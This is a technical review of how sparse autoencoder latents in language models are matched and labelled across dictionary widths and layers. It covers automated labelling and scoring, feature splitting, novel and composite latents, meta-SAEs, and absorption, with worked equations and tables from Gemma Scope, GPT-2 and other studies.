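# Matching and Naming Sparse Autoencoder Features Across Dictionary Widths and Layers

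## Dictionaries, latents and their labels

A sparse autoencoder (SAE), or dictionary, is a small neural network that reconstructs a larger network's internal activity using a few active units from a set of thousands or millions. Researchers train dictionaries on language models because the units tend to be easier to interpret than the model's own neurons. For example, one unit fires on apostrophes and another on legal terms. A short text label records what each unit seems to respond to. The units depend on the dictionary as well as the model, so a second dictionary trained on the same model, with more units or at another layer, yields a different set of units with its own labels. Some of these units closely match one in the old set, some cover only part of what an old unit covered, and some have no counterpart. Matching means finding which units correspond, and naming means writing labels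 that still make sense when the two sets are compared.

### Where a dictionary sits in a model

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and changes that vector layer by layer until it can predict the next token. These vectors are the model's activations. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023) used Pythia-70M, a small model whose main vector has 512 entries, for some of the early dictionaries.

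Single entries are hard to interpret because many of them respond to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is superposition, in which the model represents more features than it has dimensions by storing them as overlapping directions in the vector space. A dictionary is an attempt to recover those directions. Here, "feature" means the property of the text or the model, and "latent" means the dictionary unit meant to capture it. Many papers use "feature" for both.

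In each layer of the model, an attention sublayer brings in information from earlier tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP) then works on each token separately. Both add their output to the residual stream, a running vector through which earlier layers pass information to later ones. The attention output, the MLP output, and the residual stream after the MLP are therefore natural places for a dictionary, and *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024) used all three.

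The exact site matters for any later comparison. Gemma Scope takes the attention output before the sublayer's final linear transformation, so its latents' directions are in a different space from the residual stream's. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) takes it after that transformation for its Qwen3 dictionaries.

### The equations

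Let $x$ be an activation vector with $n$ entries. A dictionary with $M$ latents computes

$$f(x) = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}})$$

$$\hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,f(x) + b_{\text{dec}} = b_{\text{dec}} + \sum_{i=1}^{M} f_i(x)\,d_i$$

The first line is the encoder. Each row of $W_{\text{enc}}$ is one latent's encoder direction, and $f_i(x)$ is how strongly latent $i$ fires on this token. The second line is the decoder. The column $d_i$ of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the latent's decoder direction, the vector it adds to the reconstruction $\hat{x}$ when it is active. The dictionary's width, $M$, is much larger than $n$.

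Cunningham and colleagues tied the encoder and decoder matrices together, so each latent had a single direction for both detecting a feature and reconstructing it. In Gemma Scope, Lieberum and colleagues started the two directions out equal but let them diverge during training. Two latents from modern dictionaries can therefore add the same direction to the reconstruction but activate on different inputs. Gemma Scope also keeps every decoder direction at length 1, so the cosine of the angle between two of them equals their dot product.

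Training minimizes the squared error $\|x - \hat{x}\|^2$ plus a penalty for using many latents, weighted by a coefficient $\lambda$. The usual measure of sparsity is L0, the average number of active latents per token. Because $\lambda$ is set separately from width, width and sparsity are separate choices, and a fair comparison of two widths has to account for both.

The function $\sigma$ decides which latents are active:

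- ReLU sets negative values to zero and keeps every positive one, with a penalty on the sum of the activations to hold their number down.
- TopK keeps the $K$ largest values and sets the rest to zero.
- JumpReLU keeps a value only if it exceeds a threshold that training has set for that particular latent.

Suppose four latents have values of 0.2, 1.5, 0.9 and −0.4 before $\sigma$ acts. ReLU leaves the first three active, TopK with $K = 2$ leaves the second and third, and JumpReLU with thresholds of 0.5, 0.5, 1.0 and 0.5 leaves only the second. The number of active latents can vary from token to token with JumpReLU but not with plain TopK. Some matching measures count the tokens on which two latents fire together, so they depend on the activation rule as well as on the directions.

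### How a latent gets its label

A million latents are too many for people to label by hand, so language models write the labels. Cunningham and colleagues used a method that Bills and colleagues had devised for single neurons. A language model was given texts on which a latent fired and wrote a description of the latent. It then predicted, from the description alone, how strongly the latent would fire on other texts. The label's score, now called the simulation score, was the correlation between predicted and actual activations. Scores varied widely among the first five latents of one early dictionary. The label "instances of the letter 'W' and words beginning with 'w'" scored 0.55, "legal terms and court case references" scored 0.19, and "actions performed by a subject or object" scored −0.11.

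The procedure now widely used follows Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*. They recorded where each latent fired over 10 million tokens of web text. For each latent, they then gave a language model, the explainer, 40 excerpts of 32 tokens, marking the tokens where the latent fired and listing how strongly it fired on each. They asked the explainer to describe the common pattern concisely. At their prices, labeling a million latents would cost about 200 dollars.

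Another model call scores the label. In detection scoring, the scorer receives the label and a set of excerpts, and predicts whether the latent fires anywhere in each excerpt. Paulo and colleagues used 100 excerpts on which the latent fired, ten from each tenth of its activation range, and 100 on which it did not. A scorer that accepts 85 of the firing excerpts and 15 of the others is right in 170 of 200 cases, an accuracy of 0.85. Fuzzing applies the same test to tokens. Some tokens in each excerpt are marked, and the scorer predicts whether the latent fires on them. Both methods cost at most a fifth as much as simulation. Their scores loosely track human judgment, with rank correlations of 0.69 for fuzzing and 0.59 for detection against human ratings of 81 labels.

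A latent's label depends on which excerpts the explainer sees. Paulo and colleagues found that an explainer given only the strongest-activating excerpts writes concise, specific labels that miss much of the latent's weaker activity. Excerpts from the whole activation range produce broader labels, sometimes too broad to mean much. Because the same latent can get a narrow or a broad label depending on how excerpts are sampled, a difference in breadth between two labels is poor evidence that the latents differ.

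The labelling method has changed little since then. In *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders*, Dugan, McDougall and colleagues (2026) gave a Gemini model ten documents per latent, sampled across the latent's activation range, and asked for a label of at most 20 words. They checked each label by having the model predict how strongly the latent fired on each of 50 documents.

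In all of these procedures, the explainer labels one latent at a time from that latent's excerpts, sometimes with additional information. Neuronpedia's *np_max-act-logits*, a labeling method on a public database of latents, adds the ten output tokens that the latent promotes most. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) adds texts on which the latent does not activate, but describes no step that picks those texts from the ones that activate a related latent. The explainer does not receive the labels of neighboring latents or the corresponding latent in a narrower dictionary, and no step in the procedure relates one label to another.

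Suppose a narrow dictionary has a latent for legal language in general and a wider one has a latent for court citations only. An explainer that labels each latent separately may well write "legal terms" for both. Detection scoring would probably miss the error because random web text seldom contains legal language that doesn't activate the citation latent, though harder test examples can expose it. Two nearly identical latents can also easily get differently worded labels, leading a reader to take them for different things.

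Some public labels are too broad. In *SAEExplainer*, He, Zhao and colleagues (2026) examined a latent in layer 31 of Gemma 2 9B whose public label was "coding syntax and elements related to web development or programming instructions". Their explainer linked it to the Dart programming language and its core library. A sentence written to fit the public label did not activate the latent, while one written to fit the Dart label activated it at 135.5, above its recorded maximum of 80.6. A reader comparing public labels alone could not have distinguished this latent from a general programming latent.

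Scores do not make such a comparison reliable, because the score of any single latent is unstable. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) rescored the same latents while changing one part of the pipeline at a time. They measured stability with the intraclass correlation, the share of the total variance in scores that comes from lasting differences between latents; values below 0.5 count as poor. Detection was the most stable of their four scores. On Pythia-160M, its intraclass correlation was 0.82 when they only reworded the labels and 0.75 when they changed the explainer, but 0.18 when they drew a new random set of examples and 0.15 when they changed the text corpus. Part of the drop from changing the corpus is expected, since some latents are specific to one kind of text, but this does not explain the drop from drawing new examples.

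The averages do not show this, because the mean detection score stayed between 0.655 and 0.688 across four corpora. If a child latent's label scores 0.80 and its parent's scores 0.70 on a single draw, it seems safest to conclude nothing from the gap. The study could compare different dictionary architectures only through their overall score distributions, because nobody had matched the latents across them.

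### The public dictionaries and labels

Until 2024 most dictionaries on larger models covered a single layer, and several of the models were proprietary. Gemma Scope then covered multiple layers of Google's open Gemma 2 models. Its main release has more than 400 JumpReLU dictionaries with over 30 million latents in total, though many of the latents probably overlap. The release supports two kinds of comparison.

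To study feature splitting, in which several narrower latents in a wide dictionary replace one broad latent, Lieberum and colleagues trained series of six dictionaries at a single site, doubling the width each time from about 16,000 to about 524,000 latents. One series is on the residual stream after layer 12 of the 2B model, and another is after layer 20 of the 9B model. The dictionaries in a series have matching sparsity coefficients, but the narrowest was trained on 4 billion tokens and the others on 8 billion. Gemma Scope also has dictionaries with about a million latents, but these used a different range of sparsity coefficients and are not part of the series.

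Gemma Scope has dictionaries of equal width at every layer and at all three sites, to allow comparison across layers. Its 2025 successor, Gemma Scope 2, is organized similarly and covers the Gemma 3 models, which range from 270 million to 27 billion parameters.

| Models | Comparison | Layers | Widths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | across widths | 12 | 16K, 33K, 66K, 131K, 262K, 524K |
| Gemma 2 9B | across widths | 20 | 16K, 33K, 66K, 131K, 262K, 524K |
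| Gemma 2 2B | across layers | all 26 | 16K, 66K |
| Gemma 2 9B | across layers | all 42 | 16K, 131K |
| Gemma 3, five sizes | across widths | four per model | 16K, 64K, 256K, 1M (residual stream only) |
| Gemma 3, five sizes | across layers | all | 16K, 256K |

For Gemma Scope 2, McDougall and colleagues trained extra copies of the dictionary from different random seeds for one combination of width and sparsity in each group of four layers. These copies give a baseline for how much two dictionaries with the same width and layer differ. The team also made the chat-model dictionaries by further training the base-model ones, so each chat-model latent has an obvious predecessor in the base-model dictionary, which latents don't have when the dictionaries differ in width or layer.

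Wider dictionaries also give the explainer fewer examples to work from. Lieberum and colleagues found that most latents fire less often as width grows. When Paulo and colleagues ran their 10 million tokens through the Gemma 2 9B dictionaries, about 10% of latents at width 16K fired fewer than 200 times. At width 131K, 30% did, and half of those never fired. Using text closer to the training data reduced the problem but did not eliminate it. So narrow latents, which need the most precise labels, often have the fewest examples.

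Most of the labels are on Neuronpedia, an open-source platform created by Johnny Lin, where users can search more than 50 million latents and other vectors. A latent's page shows its label, the texts that activate it most, the output tokens it makes more or less likely, and how often it fires. Visitors can test the latent on their own text and download all labels for free. Some pages also list the latents with the highest cosine similarity, but the label is not based on that list.

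These labels come from more than one method. He, Zhao and colleagues report that the default labels come from GPT-4o-mini, while labels from GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 exist for some latents. In one layer of Gemma 2 9B, texts written from the default labels triggered the right latent 21% of the time, compared with 39% and 40% for labels from the two stronger models. In late 2025, Neuronpedia's *Fall Update* announced new labels from a better explainer for part of Gemma Scope. For the base 2B and 9B models, the update covered only every second layer within a certain range, so no two adjacent layers both got new labels. It also left out layer 12 of the 2B model and layer 20 of the 9B model, which have the width ladders. Anyone comparing labels across those dictionaries should first check which explainer produced each one.

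In 2024, Lieberum and colleagues listed matching latents across adjacent layers and better understanding feature splitting among the open problems. McDougall and colleagues listed both again in 2025. For a researcher comparing two of these dictionaries, the problems are to determine which latents in one correspond to which in the other, and what a matched latent's label should include about how it differs from its match.

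## What a wider dictionary does to a latent: splitting, new latents and composites

In feature splitting, a wider dictionary might replace a latent for legal language with latents for court citations and contract clauses. The legal latent is the parent and the narrower ones are its children. If the narrow dictionary also has a latent for French, the wider one might have a composite latent for French statutes, which fires where both old latents fired. If no old latent captured crossword clues, a latent for them in the wider dictionary is novel, because it carries information that the narrow dictionary lacks. Many other latents persist, with almost the same direction in both dictionaries.

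These differences affect naming. A child's label can describe how the child narrows its parent, but a composite has at least two parents to mention, and a novel latent has no parent.

### How a latent splits

Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) coined the term "feature splitting" in *Towards Monosemanticity*. They trained dictionaries of several widths on the MLP activations of a one-layer language model with 512 MLP neurons. Their clearest example is base64, an encoding that turns arbitrary data into strings of letters, digits and a few symbols. The dictionary with 512 latents had one base64 latent, which seemed to fire on every token of such strings. The dictionary with 4,096 latents had three, and the one with 16,384 had many more.

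The three latents at width 4,096 together covered about the same tokens as the original one. One fired mostly on letters and another mostly on digits. These two promoted nearly the same next tokens, except that the digit latent gave much less weight to further digits. The tokenizer merges neighboring digits into one token, so a second digit token rarely follows the first, which probably explains the difference. The team saw no obvious rule for the third latent until they decoded its strongest examples and found readable text, which the strongest examples of the other two did not contain.

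Bricken and colleagues conjectured that a dictionary of unlimited width would return some ideal set of features, many of them in clusters with similar directions. On this view, a dictionary with too few latents for a whole cluster returns fewer, broader latents that cover roughly the same features. The conjecture would explain some odd latents in narrow dictionaries, such as one that fires whenever a word's first token is the letter P. In wider dictionaries, the team found many latents for P, each specific to a context.

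Splitting also occurs in much larger models. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained dictionaries with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents on the middle layer of Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. A San Francisco latent in the narrowest dictionary split into two latents in the next and eleven in the widest. The two wider dictionaries also had a group of earthquake latents, and none of the nearest latents in the narrowest dictionary seemed related to them, so splitting accounts for only part of what a wider dictionary adds.

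A parent latent can also remain alongside its children. *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) compares dictionaries of three widths trained on embeddings of astronomy papers (one vector per text). A latent for periodicity is present at all three widths, and more specific related latents appear as the width grows. In another group of nearest neighbors from the same dictionaries, the latents from wider dictionaries do not divide the meaning of the narrower dictionary's latent in any sensible way, so closeness alone is weak evidence of a split.

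### Why sparsity favors narrow latents

Splitting happens partly because the training objective penalizes active latents. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) illustrate this in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* with a model that represents three shapes in three colors. A dictionary with six latents can have one for each color and one for each shape, so a blue square activates two of them. If the dictionary has nine latents, it can instead have one for each combination, and a blue square activates only one. Both dictionaries reconstruct the activations equally well, so the sparsity penalty favors the one with nine combinations.

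How much a composite latent reduces the sparsity penalty depends on what the penalty measures. If it counts active latents, replacing separate blue and square latents with one "blue square" latent halves the penalty. If it adds up activation strengths, the reduction is smaller. Suppose the decoder directions for blue and square have length 1 and are at right angles, and each latent fires at strength 1, for a total of 2. Their sum has length $\sqrt{2}$, so a composite latent with a decoder direction of length 1 has to fire at about 1.41, which reduces the penalty by about 30%.

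This example also shows why splitting and composition are easy to confuse. The blue latent appears to split into blue circle, blue square and blue triangle, while the square latent appears to split by color. Each of the nine new latents looks like a child of both a color latent and a shape latent, so a label that treats blue square only as a kind of blue omits its shape.

Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, propose a way to decide when a split is worth its cost. They treat a dictionary as a code for transmitting activations and count the bits it needs, its description length. If $L_0$ is the average number of active latents, $B$ the number of bits for each activation's strength and $M$ the width, then the bits per token are at most about

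$$L_0\,(B + \log_2 M)$$

The logarithm is the number of bits needed to identify which latent fired. With a GPT-2 dictionary of 25,000 latents, 65 of them active and 7 bits for each strength, describing a token takes about 1,405 bits. Doubling the dictionary's width adds one bit for every active latent, so the wider dictionary has to use about three fewer active latents to keep the total the same. A sparsity penalty alone has no term that grows with width.

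They apply the same idea to two yes-or-no properties, $A$ and $B$, that sometimes occur together. A dictionary can have one latent for each property, and both fire when both properties are present. Or it can have three latents that never fire together, for $A$ alone, $B$ alone and the combination. If $p_A$, $p_B$ and $p_{AB}$ are the probabilities of $A$, $B$ and both together, the average number of active latents is $p_A + p_B$ in the first case and $p_A + p_B - p_{AB}$ in the second. The second number is lower whenever the properties ever coincide. The description lengths are

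$$H(p_A) + H(p_B)$$

$$H(p_A - p_{AB}) + H(p_B - p_{AB}) + H(p_{AB})$$

where $H(p)$ is the entropy, the average number of bits needed to report whether an event of probability $p$ has occurred. The table works this out for two properties that each occur on 10% of tokens.

| Tokens with both properties | Active latents, two-latent version | Active latents, three-latent version | Bits, two-latent version | Bits, three-latent version |
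|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (chance) | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.938 | 0.954 |
| 3% | 0.20 | 0.17 | 0.938 | 0.926 |
| 8% | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.938 | 0.685 |

A sparsity penalty favors the third latent in every row, even when the two properties coincide only by chance. Minimizing description length favors it only when the overlap exceeds a threshold between 2% and 3%, above which the combination is common enough to justify a separate latent.

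Sparsity and description length also disagree about hierarchies. All birds are animals, so a dictionary could have one latent that fires on every animal and another that fires only on birds. It could instead have one latent for birds and another for all other animals. If animals appear on 20% of tokens and birds on 10%, the first arrangement averages 0.30 active latents per token and the second 0.20. The first needs 0.922 bits per token if the bird latent is encoded only when the animal latent is active, and the second needs 0.938. Sparsity therefore strongly favors the second arrangement, where the animal latent is silent on birds (a case of absorption), while description length only slightly favors the first.

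Ayonrinde and colleagues tested their criterion on dictionaries for images of handwritten digits, all with the same reconstruction error. The widest and sparsest dictionary had latents that looked like whole digits from the training set. The dictionary with the shortest description had latents for pen strokes that several digits share, which seems a more useful decomposition. They did not repeat the selection on a language model. Ordinary evaluations may not expose the problem, since a dictionary can score well while splitting one feature of the network into several latents, as Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*.

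### Which latents are new

Whether a dictionary has a latent for a particular concept depends heavily on how often the concept occurs. Templeton and colleagues checked this for chemical elements, cities, animals and foods. Elements that appear often in the training text almost always had a latent and rare ones usually had none, but wider dictionaries had latents for rarer concepts. A dictionary was more likely than not to have a latent for a concept once the concept's frequency reached roughly one divided by the number of live latents. That number can be much smaller than the dictionary's width, since about 65% of the latents in the 34-million-latent dictionary were dead, meaning they never fired on a sample of 10 million tokens.

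A narrow dictionary can represent a concept without having a single latent for it. Templeton and colleagues note that latents for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" could together specify New York City. A New York City latent in a wider dictionary would then be a composite. To tell a composite from a latent that captures new information, one needs to know whether the narrow dictionary already reconstructs that information.

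Leask and colleagues tested this directly with a method called SAE stitching. They trained eight dictionaries on the residual stream at layer 8 of GPT-2 small, with widths from 768 to 98,304 and the same sparsity coefficient. A dictionary's reconstruction is a sum of separate contributions from its latents, so they could take one latent from a wider dictionary, with its encoder and decoder directions, and add its contribution to a narrower dictionary's output.

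The effect on the error follows from a short calculation. Let $r = x - \hat{x}$ be the part of the activation that the narrow dictionary fails to reconstruct. If the inserted latent fires at strength $f$ and has decoder direction $d$ of length 1, the squared error changes by

$$\|r - f d\|^2 - \|r\|^2 = f^2 - 2f\,(d \cdot r)$$

This is negative only if $d \cdot r$ is more than half of $f$. Suppose the latent fires at 4. If the narrow dictionary has left 3 units along $d$ unexplained, adding the latent reduces the squared error by 8, even though the narrow dictionary already captures some of what the latent adds. If the narrow dictionary has left only 0.5 units unexplained, the latent mostly duplicates what is already there, and the error rises by 12.

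Leask and colleagues inserted each latent of a 1,536-latent dictionary, one at a time, into a 768-latent dictionary. The change in reconstruction error depended strongly on the latent's highest decoder cosine with any latent in the narrow dictionary. The error mostly fell when this cosine was below about 0.7 and mostly rose when it was above, so they called latents below 0.7 novel and those above it reconstruction latents. Of the 657 novel latents, 628 reduced the error and 29 increased it. Of the 879 reconstruction latents, 598 increased it and 281 reduced it. A low cosine is therefore good evidence that a latent is new, but a cosine above 0.7 is weaker evidence that it is not, since almost a third of those latents still reduced the error on their own. Inserting all 657 novel latents together reduced the error by almost 10%.

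One of the novel latents fires on the phrase "make sure". Its nearest counterparts in the narrow dictionary have a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with it. The narrow dictionary's mean squared error is 3.29 on tokens where this latent fires and 2.70 elsewhere. The wider dictionary's error rises less on those tokens, from 2.23 to 2.52, so the narrow dictionary seems to lack something specific to "make sure". By contrast, another latent in the wider dictionary has a counterpart with a cosine similarity of 0.99, and both fire on much the same text.

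The cosine threshold that separates novel latents from reconstruction latents differs between models. When Leask and colleagues compared the 16,384-latent and 32,768-latent Gemma Scope dictionaries at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, latents tended to reduce the error only if their best match had a cosine below about 0.4. A latent whose best match has a cosine of 0.5 would be novel under the GPT-2 threshold but a reconstruction latent under the Gemma one. Anyone using a cosine threshold on another pair of dictionaries should probably rerun the insertion test first.

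Some latents also lack a match for reasons unrelated to width. When Leask and colleagues compared GPT-2 dictionaries of the same size, 94% of latents had a match above 0.7. The other 6% would count as novel even though the width had not changed. That share is small compared with the 43% of latents that were novel in the step from 768 to 1,536, but it may be larger for other kinds of dictionary. The research group EleutherAI notes that earlier work found ReLU dictionaries quite stable across random seeds, and that TopK and JumpReLU dictionaries showed more splitting on a benchmark than those with a penalty on the sum of activations. Gemma Scope uses JumpReLU, so a same-width comparison is a sensible check before calling its unmatched latents new.

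### Latents with several parents

Leask and colleagues also had to replace the narrow dictionary's existing latents to convert it fully into the wider one. They linked a narrow latent to a wide one whenever the cosine between them exceeded the threshold. The links formed separate connected groups, and Leask and colleagues swapped each group by removing all its narrow latents and inserting all its wide ones together. A single swap tended to increase the error slightly but almost always reduced the number of active latents, as expected from the sparsity argument. They added the novel latents first and then swapped the groups, moving in small steps from 768 latents to 1,536 and on to 12,288. Over the whole sequence, both the additions and the swaps improved the reconstruction on average.

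Some groups link one latent in the narrower dictionary to two in the wider one, which is ordinary splitting. Others link several latents in the narrower dictionary to one in the wider one. In these groups, the wider dictionary's latent looks like a composite. Leask and colleagues attribute such composites to the sparsity penalty, as in the blue-square example.

The threshold probably misses some composites. A direction that mixes two perpendicular directions equally has a cosine of $1/\sqrt{2}$, or about 0.71, with each, which is barely enough for a link under the GPT-2 rule. An equal mixture of three has a cosine of about 0.58 with each and gets no links, so the rule counts it as novel although the narrow dictionary has all its parts. An uneven mixture of two may be linked only to the stronger one and be misclassified as a simple child. The insertion test should catch many of the three-part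 cases, because inserting a redundant latent usually increases the error. Only 29 of the 657 unlinked latents increased it, which suggests that such mixtures were uncommon at those widths. They may be more common between dictionaries that differ more in width.

Leask and colleagues looked for composites in a much wider dictionary with a second method, the meta-SAE, which is a sparse autoencoder trained on another dictionary's decoder directions instead of a model's activations. They trained a meta-SAE with 2,304 latents, called meta-latents, on the 49,152 decoder directions of a GPT-2 dictionary. It reconstructs each decoder direction from four meta-latents on average. Because there are far fewer meta-latents than decoder directions, most meta-latents have to help reconstruct many different directions.

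The latent for Albert Einstein decomposed into meta-latents for science and scientists, famous people, space and astronomy, German, electricity, and words starting with a capital E. The latent for the Android operating system decomposed into meta-latents for mobile phones, operating systems and Californian cities. A language model could usually match a latent to the labels of its meta-latents. The meta-latents also resemble the latents of an ordinary dictionary of similar size. Replacing each meta-latent's direction with the most similar direction from such a dictionary and retraining the encoder made reconstruction only slightly worse. This is good evidence that latents in wide dictionaries share components with latents in narrow ones.

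This decomposition is weaker evidence that a wide latent is nothing more than its components. The meta-SAE explains about 55% of the variance in the decoder directions. The components listed for Einstein would also fit other famous German scientists, and whatever sets him apart may well lie in the unexplained part. The method also uses only decoder directions, so it does not test whether the Einstein latent fires when the latents for its components do, or whether GPT-2 combines those components to represent Einstein.

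Levinson (2026, *MetaSAEs*) turned this diagnostic into a training method. He trained a 20,480-latent dictionary on GPT-2 large together with a 1,800-latent meta-SAE, and penalized the dictionary when its decoder directions were easy for the meta-SAE to reconstruct. The average strength of correlation in firing between pairs of latents fell by 7.5%, and the average fuzzing score of the labels rose from 0.230 to 0.248 on a scale from −1 to 1. The squared reconstruction error rose by 9.3%.

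In an ordinary dictionary with the same settings, one latent fired on the word "too" in both of its senses, "excessively" and "also". The penalized dictionary had a separate latent for each sense. It also had three latents for "let", where the ordinary dictionary had one. But the label for the combined "too" latent scored 0.727, higher than the labels for the two separate latents, which scored 0.681 and 0.174. Separating senses seems to make latents cleaner, but it doesn't always make them easier to describe.

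### Whether broad latents disappear for good

The evidence so far suggests that widening a dictionary keeps splitting its broad latents, but Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) argue in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* that this is mostly temporary. Assuming that a model's representations are sparse combinations of a fixed set of atoms, they prove that a dictionary with suitable sparsity recovers the most common atoms first, and that wider dictionaries keep these and add rarer ones. A wide enough dictionary should then contain both parents and children. The proof guarantees recovery of only a shrinking fraction of a dictionary's latents as width grows, so the argument depends mostly on the experiments.

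They trained dictionaries of nine widths, from 512 to 131,072 latents, on the outputs of two large embedding models. At width 4,096, 72.6% of decoder directions for one model and 69.4% for the other had a match with cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in every wider dictionary. When they matched latents by the correlation of their activations instead, the figures were 59.7% and 66.4%. This result is compatible with the many novel latents that Leask and colleagues found, because they counted latents in the wider dictionary that were missing from the narrower one, rather than narrow latents that persisted. Seventy percent of 4,096 latents is about 2,900, a little over 2% of a dictionary with 131,072, so most of the wide dictionary can be different even when most of the narrow one persists.

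Peng and colleagues also found broad latents that vanished and returned. One fires on words that begin with "a". The table gives the share of words it fired on at three widths, for each of four two-letter beginnings.

| Width | "ah" | "ab" | "ap" | "as" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 100% | 96% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 100% | 24% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 100% | 95% | 93% | 98% |

At width 2,048, the general latent failed to fire on most words with three of the four beginnings ("ab", "ap" and "as"), and separate latents fired on them instead. By width 131,072, the general latent fired on these words again, alongside latents for the two-letter beginnings. Its decoder direction hardly changed across the three widths, so comparing directions would match the latent at every width but miss its failures at the middle one.

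Sparsity probably caused the dip. The 2,048-latent dictionary allowed 32 active latents per text and the widest allowed 128. When Peng and colleagues allowed the narrower dictionaries 128 as well, the dip disappeared. A latent that seems to have split because of width may instead have split because the limit on active latents was too tight. This could apply to the GPT-2 dictionaries that Leask and colleagues used, which had about 35 to 44 active latents per token. How far it applies is still unknown, because Peng and colleagues tested only embedding models and list the residual stream of language models as a next step.

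Even if most broad latents persist or return, the links between two particular dictionaries may not form a tree. In 2023, Bricken and colleagues followed three latents for technical text from a dictionary of width 512 through wider ones, linking latents that fired on similar tokens. A general latent for the word "the" in mathematical writing, which promoted words such as "denominator" and "theorem", was linked to a narrower one for machine learning, which promoted "dataset" and "classifier". But some latents in the wider dictionaries were linked to more than one latent at the previous width, so branches merged as well as split.

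A latent with a single parent may still not be a narrower version of it. Peng and colleagues describe a latent at width 4,096 that fires on the word "transform", on the Transformers film franchise and on electrical transformers. The widest dictionary has separate latents for these. A graph of links would show them as children of one parent, but a label such as "transformation, specifically electrical transformers" would wrongly present electrical transformers as a kind of transformation. Anyone labeling latents in a wider dictionary therefore has to find out how many parents each one has, which may be none, and then check that the parent stands for a single idea that the child could narrow.

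## When a child leaves a gap in its parent: absorption and hedging

Even a parent latent that represents a single concept can fail to fire on some inputs its label covers. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024) calls one form of this failure absorption. The general latent remains in the dictionary, but on certain inputs a more specific latent fires in its place and also adds the general latent's direction to the reconstruction.

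A feature can split without leaving such a gap, and Gemma Scope has examples with and without one. In one dictionary at layer 0, one latent fires on tokens that begin with a lowercase "l" and another on tokens that begin with a capital "L". Together they cover the letter, and their labels would make the division clear. In a dictionary at layer 3, a latent fires on most tokens that begin with "s" but not on "short", where a latent for that word fires instead, and the label "starts with S" does not show this exception.

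*HiPACE* (Zhang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) uses "absorption" in a nearly opposite sense, to mean that the children collapse into a shared parent direction, so the specific latents go missing.

### Why sparsity favors the gap

Chanin and colleagues explain absorption with a dictionary of two latents. Let $f_1$ be the direction of the parent feature ("starts with S") and $f_2$ the direction of the child feature (the word "short"). Both have length 1, they are at right angles, and each has strength 1 when present. The child never occurs without the parent, so the activation is $0$, $f_1$ or $f_1 + f_2$. The latents have these encoder directions $e$ and decoder directions $d$, with $\delta$ between 0 and 1:

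$$e_1 = f_1 - \delta f_2, \qquad e_2 = f_2$$

$$d_1 = f_1, \qquad d_2 = f_2 + \delta f_1$$

At $\delta = 0$, each latent handles one feature. As $\delta$ grows, the parent's encoder responds less when the child is present, and the child's decoder makes up the difference. Write $z_1$ and $z_2$ for the strengths at which the latents fire, using ReLU and no biases. When only the parent feature is present, $z_1 = 1$ and $z_2 = 0$, so the reconstruction is $f_1$. When both are present, $z_1 = 1 - \delta$ and $z_2 = 1$, and the reconstruction is

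$$(1 - \delta)f_1 + (f_2 + \delta f_1) = f_1 + f_2$$

The reconstruction is therefore perfect for every $\delta$, and only the sparsity penalty can favor one value over another. If $p_{10}$ is the probability of the parent alone and $p_{11}$ that of both together, the average sum of activations is

$$p_{10} + p_{11}(2 - \delta)$$

The penalty falls steadily as $\delta$ rises and is lowest at $\delta = 1$, where the parent latent does not activate on "short". The table uses a parent that occurs on 25% of inputs and a child that occurs on 5%.

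| $\delta$ | Parent latent's activation when both features are present | Average penalty | Average penalty with decoder directions of length 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.300 | 0.300 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.275 | 0.281 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.250 | 0.271 |

The last column deals with a limitation that Shi and colleagues point out. In the construction, the child's decoder vector gets longer as $\delta$ rises, whereas many dictionaries, including Gemma Scope's, hold decoder directions at length 1. At that fixed length, the child latent must fire at $\sqrt{1 + \delta^2}$ instead of 1. The saving is smaller, but the penalty still falls all the way to $\delta = 1$. A penalty that counts active latents doesn't fall until $\delta$ reaches 1, when the parent latent is no longer active. $\delta$ also affects both the angle between the two decoder directions and how often the latents fire together, which complicates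 matching.

Shi and colleagues also note that the argument covers only one family of weights, so it does not prove that the best possible dictionary absorbs. Small training runs suggest, though, that ordinary training finds the absorbing solution. Chanin and colleagues trained a four-latent dictionary on artificial activations with four features. It recovered all four when they occurred independently. When one feature (the child) occurred only with another (the parent), the parent's latent stopped firing whenever the child was present, and the child's decoder direction became a mixture of both. The two unrelated features were unaffected.

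Absorption can also be partial. If the parent feature varies in strength, a child latent that adds a fixed amount of the parent direction will often add too much or too little. In a run with such variation, the parent latent fired at 1.00 when its feature occurred alone at full strength, but at 0.22 when the child was also present. When the parent feature's strength fell to 0.75 with the child present, the parent latent did not fire. In another run, the child feature occurred without its parent 5% of the time, and the parent latent fired at 0.67 when both were present. Loose hierarchies, which are probably common among topics, may therefore weaken a parent latent more often than they stop it from firing.

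### The first-letter experiments

Measuring absorption in a real model requires knowing when a parent latent should fire. Spelling is convenient because the first letter of every token is known. Chanin and colleagues gave Gemma 2 2B prompts containing solved examples, followed by a token and the words "has the first letter:". They trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, on labeled examples to read the first letter from the residual stream at that token. They then compared the probe with latents from the 16K and 65K Gemma Scope dictionaries.

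No dictionary had latents that matched the probe. In sparse dictionaries, the best latent for a letter tended to have high precision (most tokens it fired on began with the letter) but low recall (it missed many that did). Dictionaries with more active latents tended to show the reverse.

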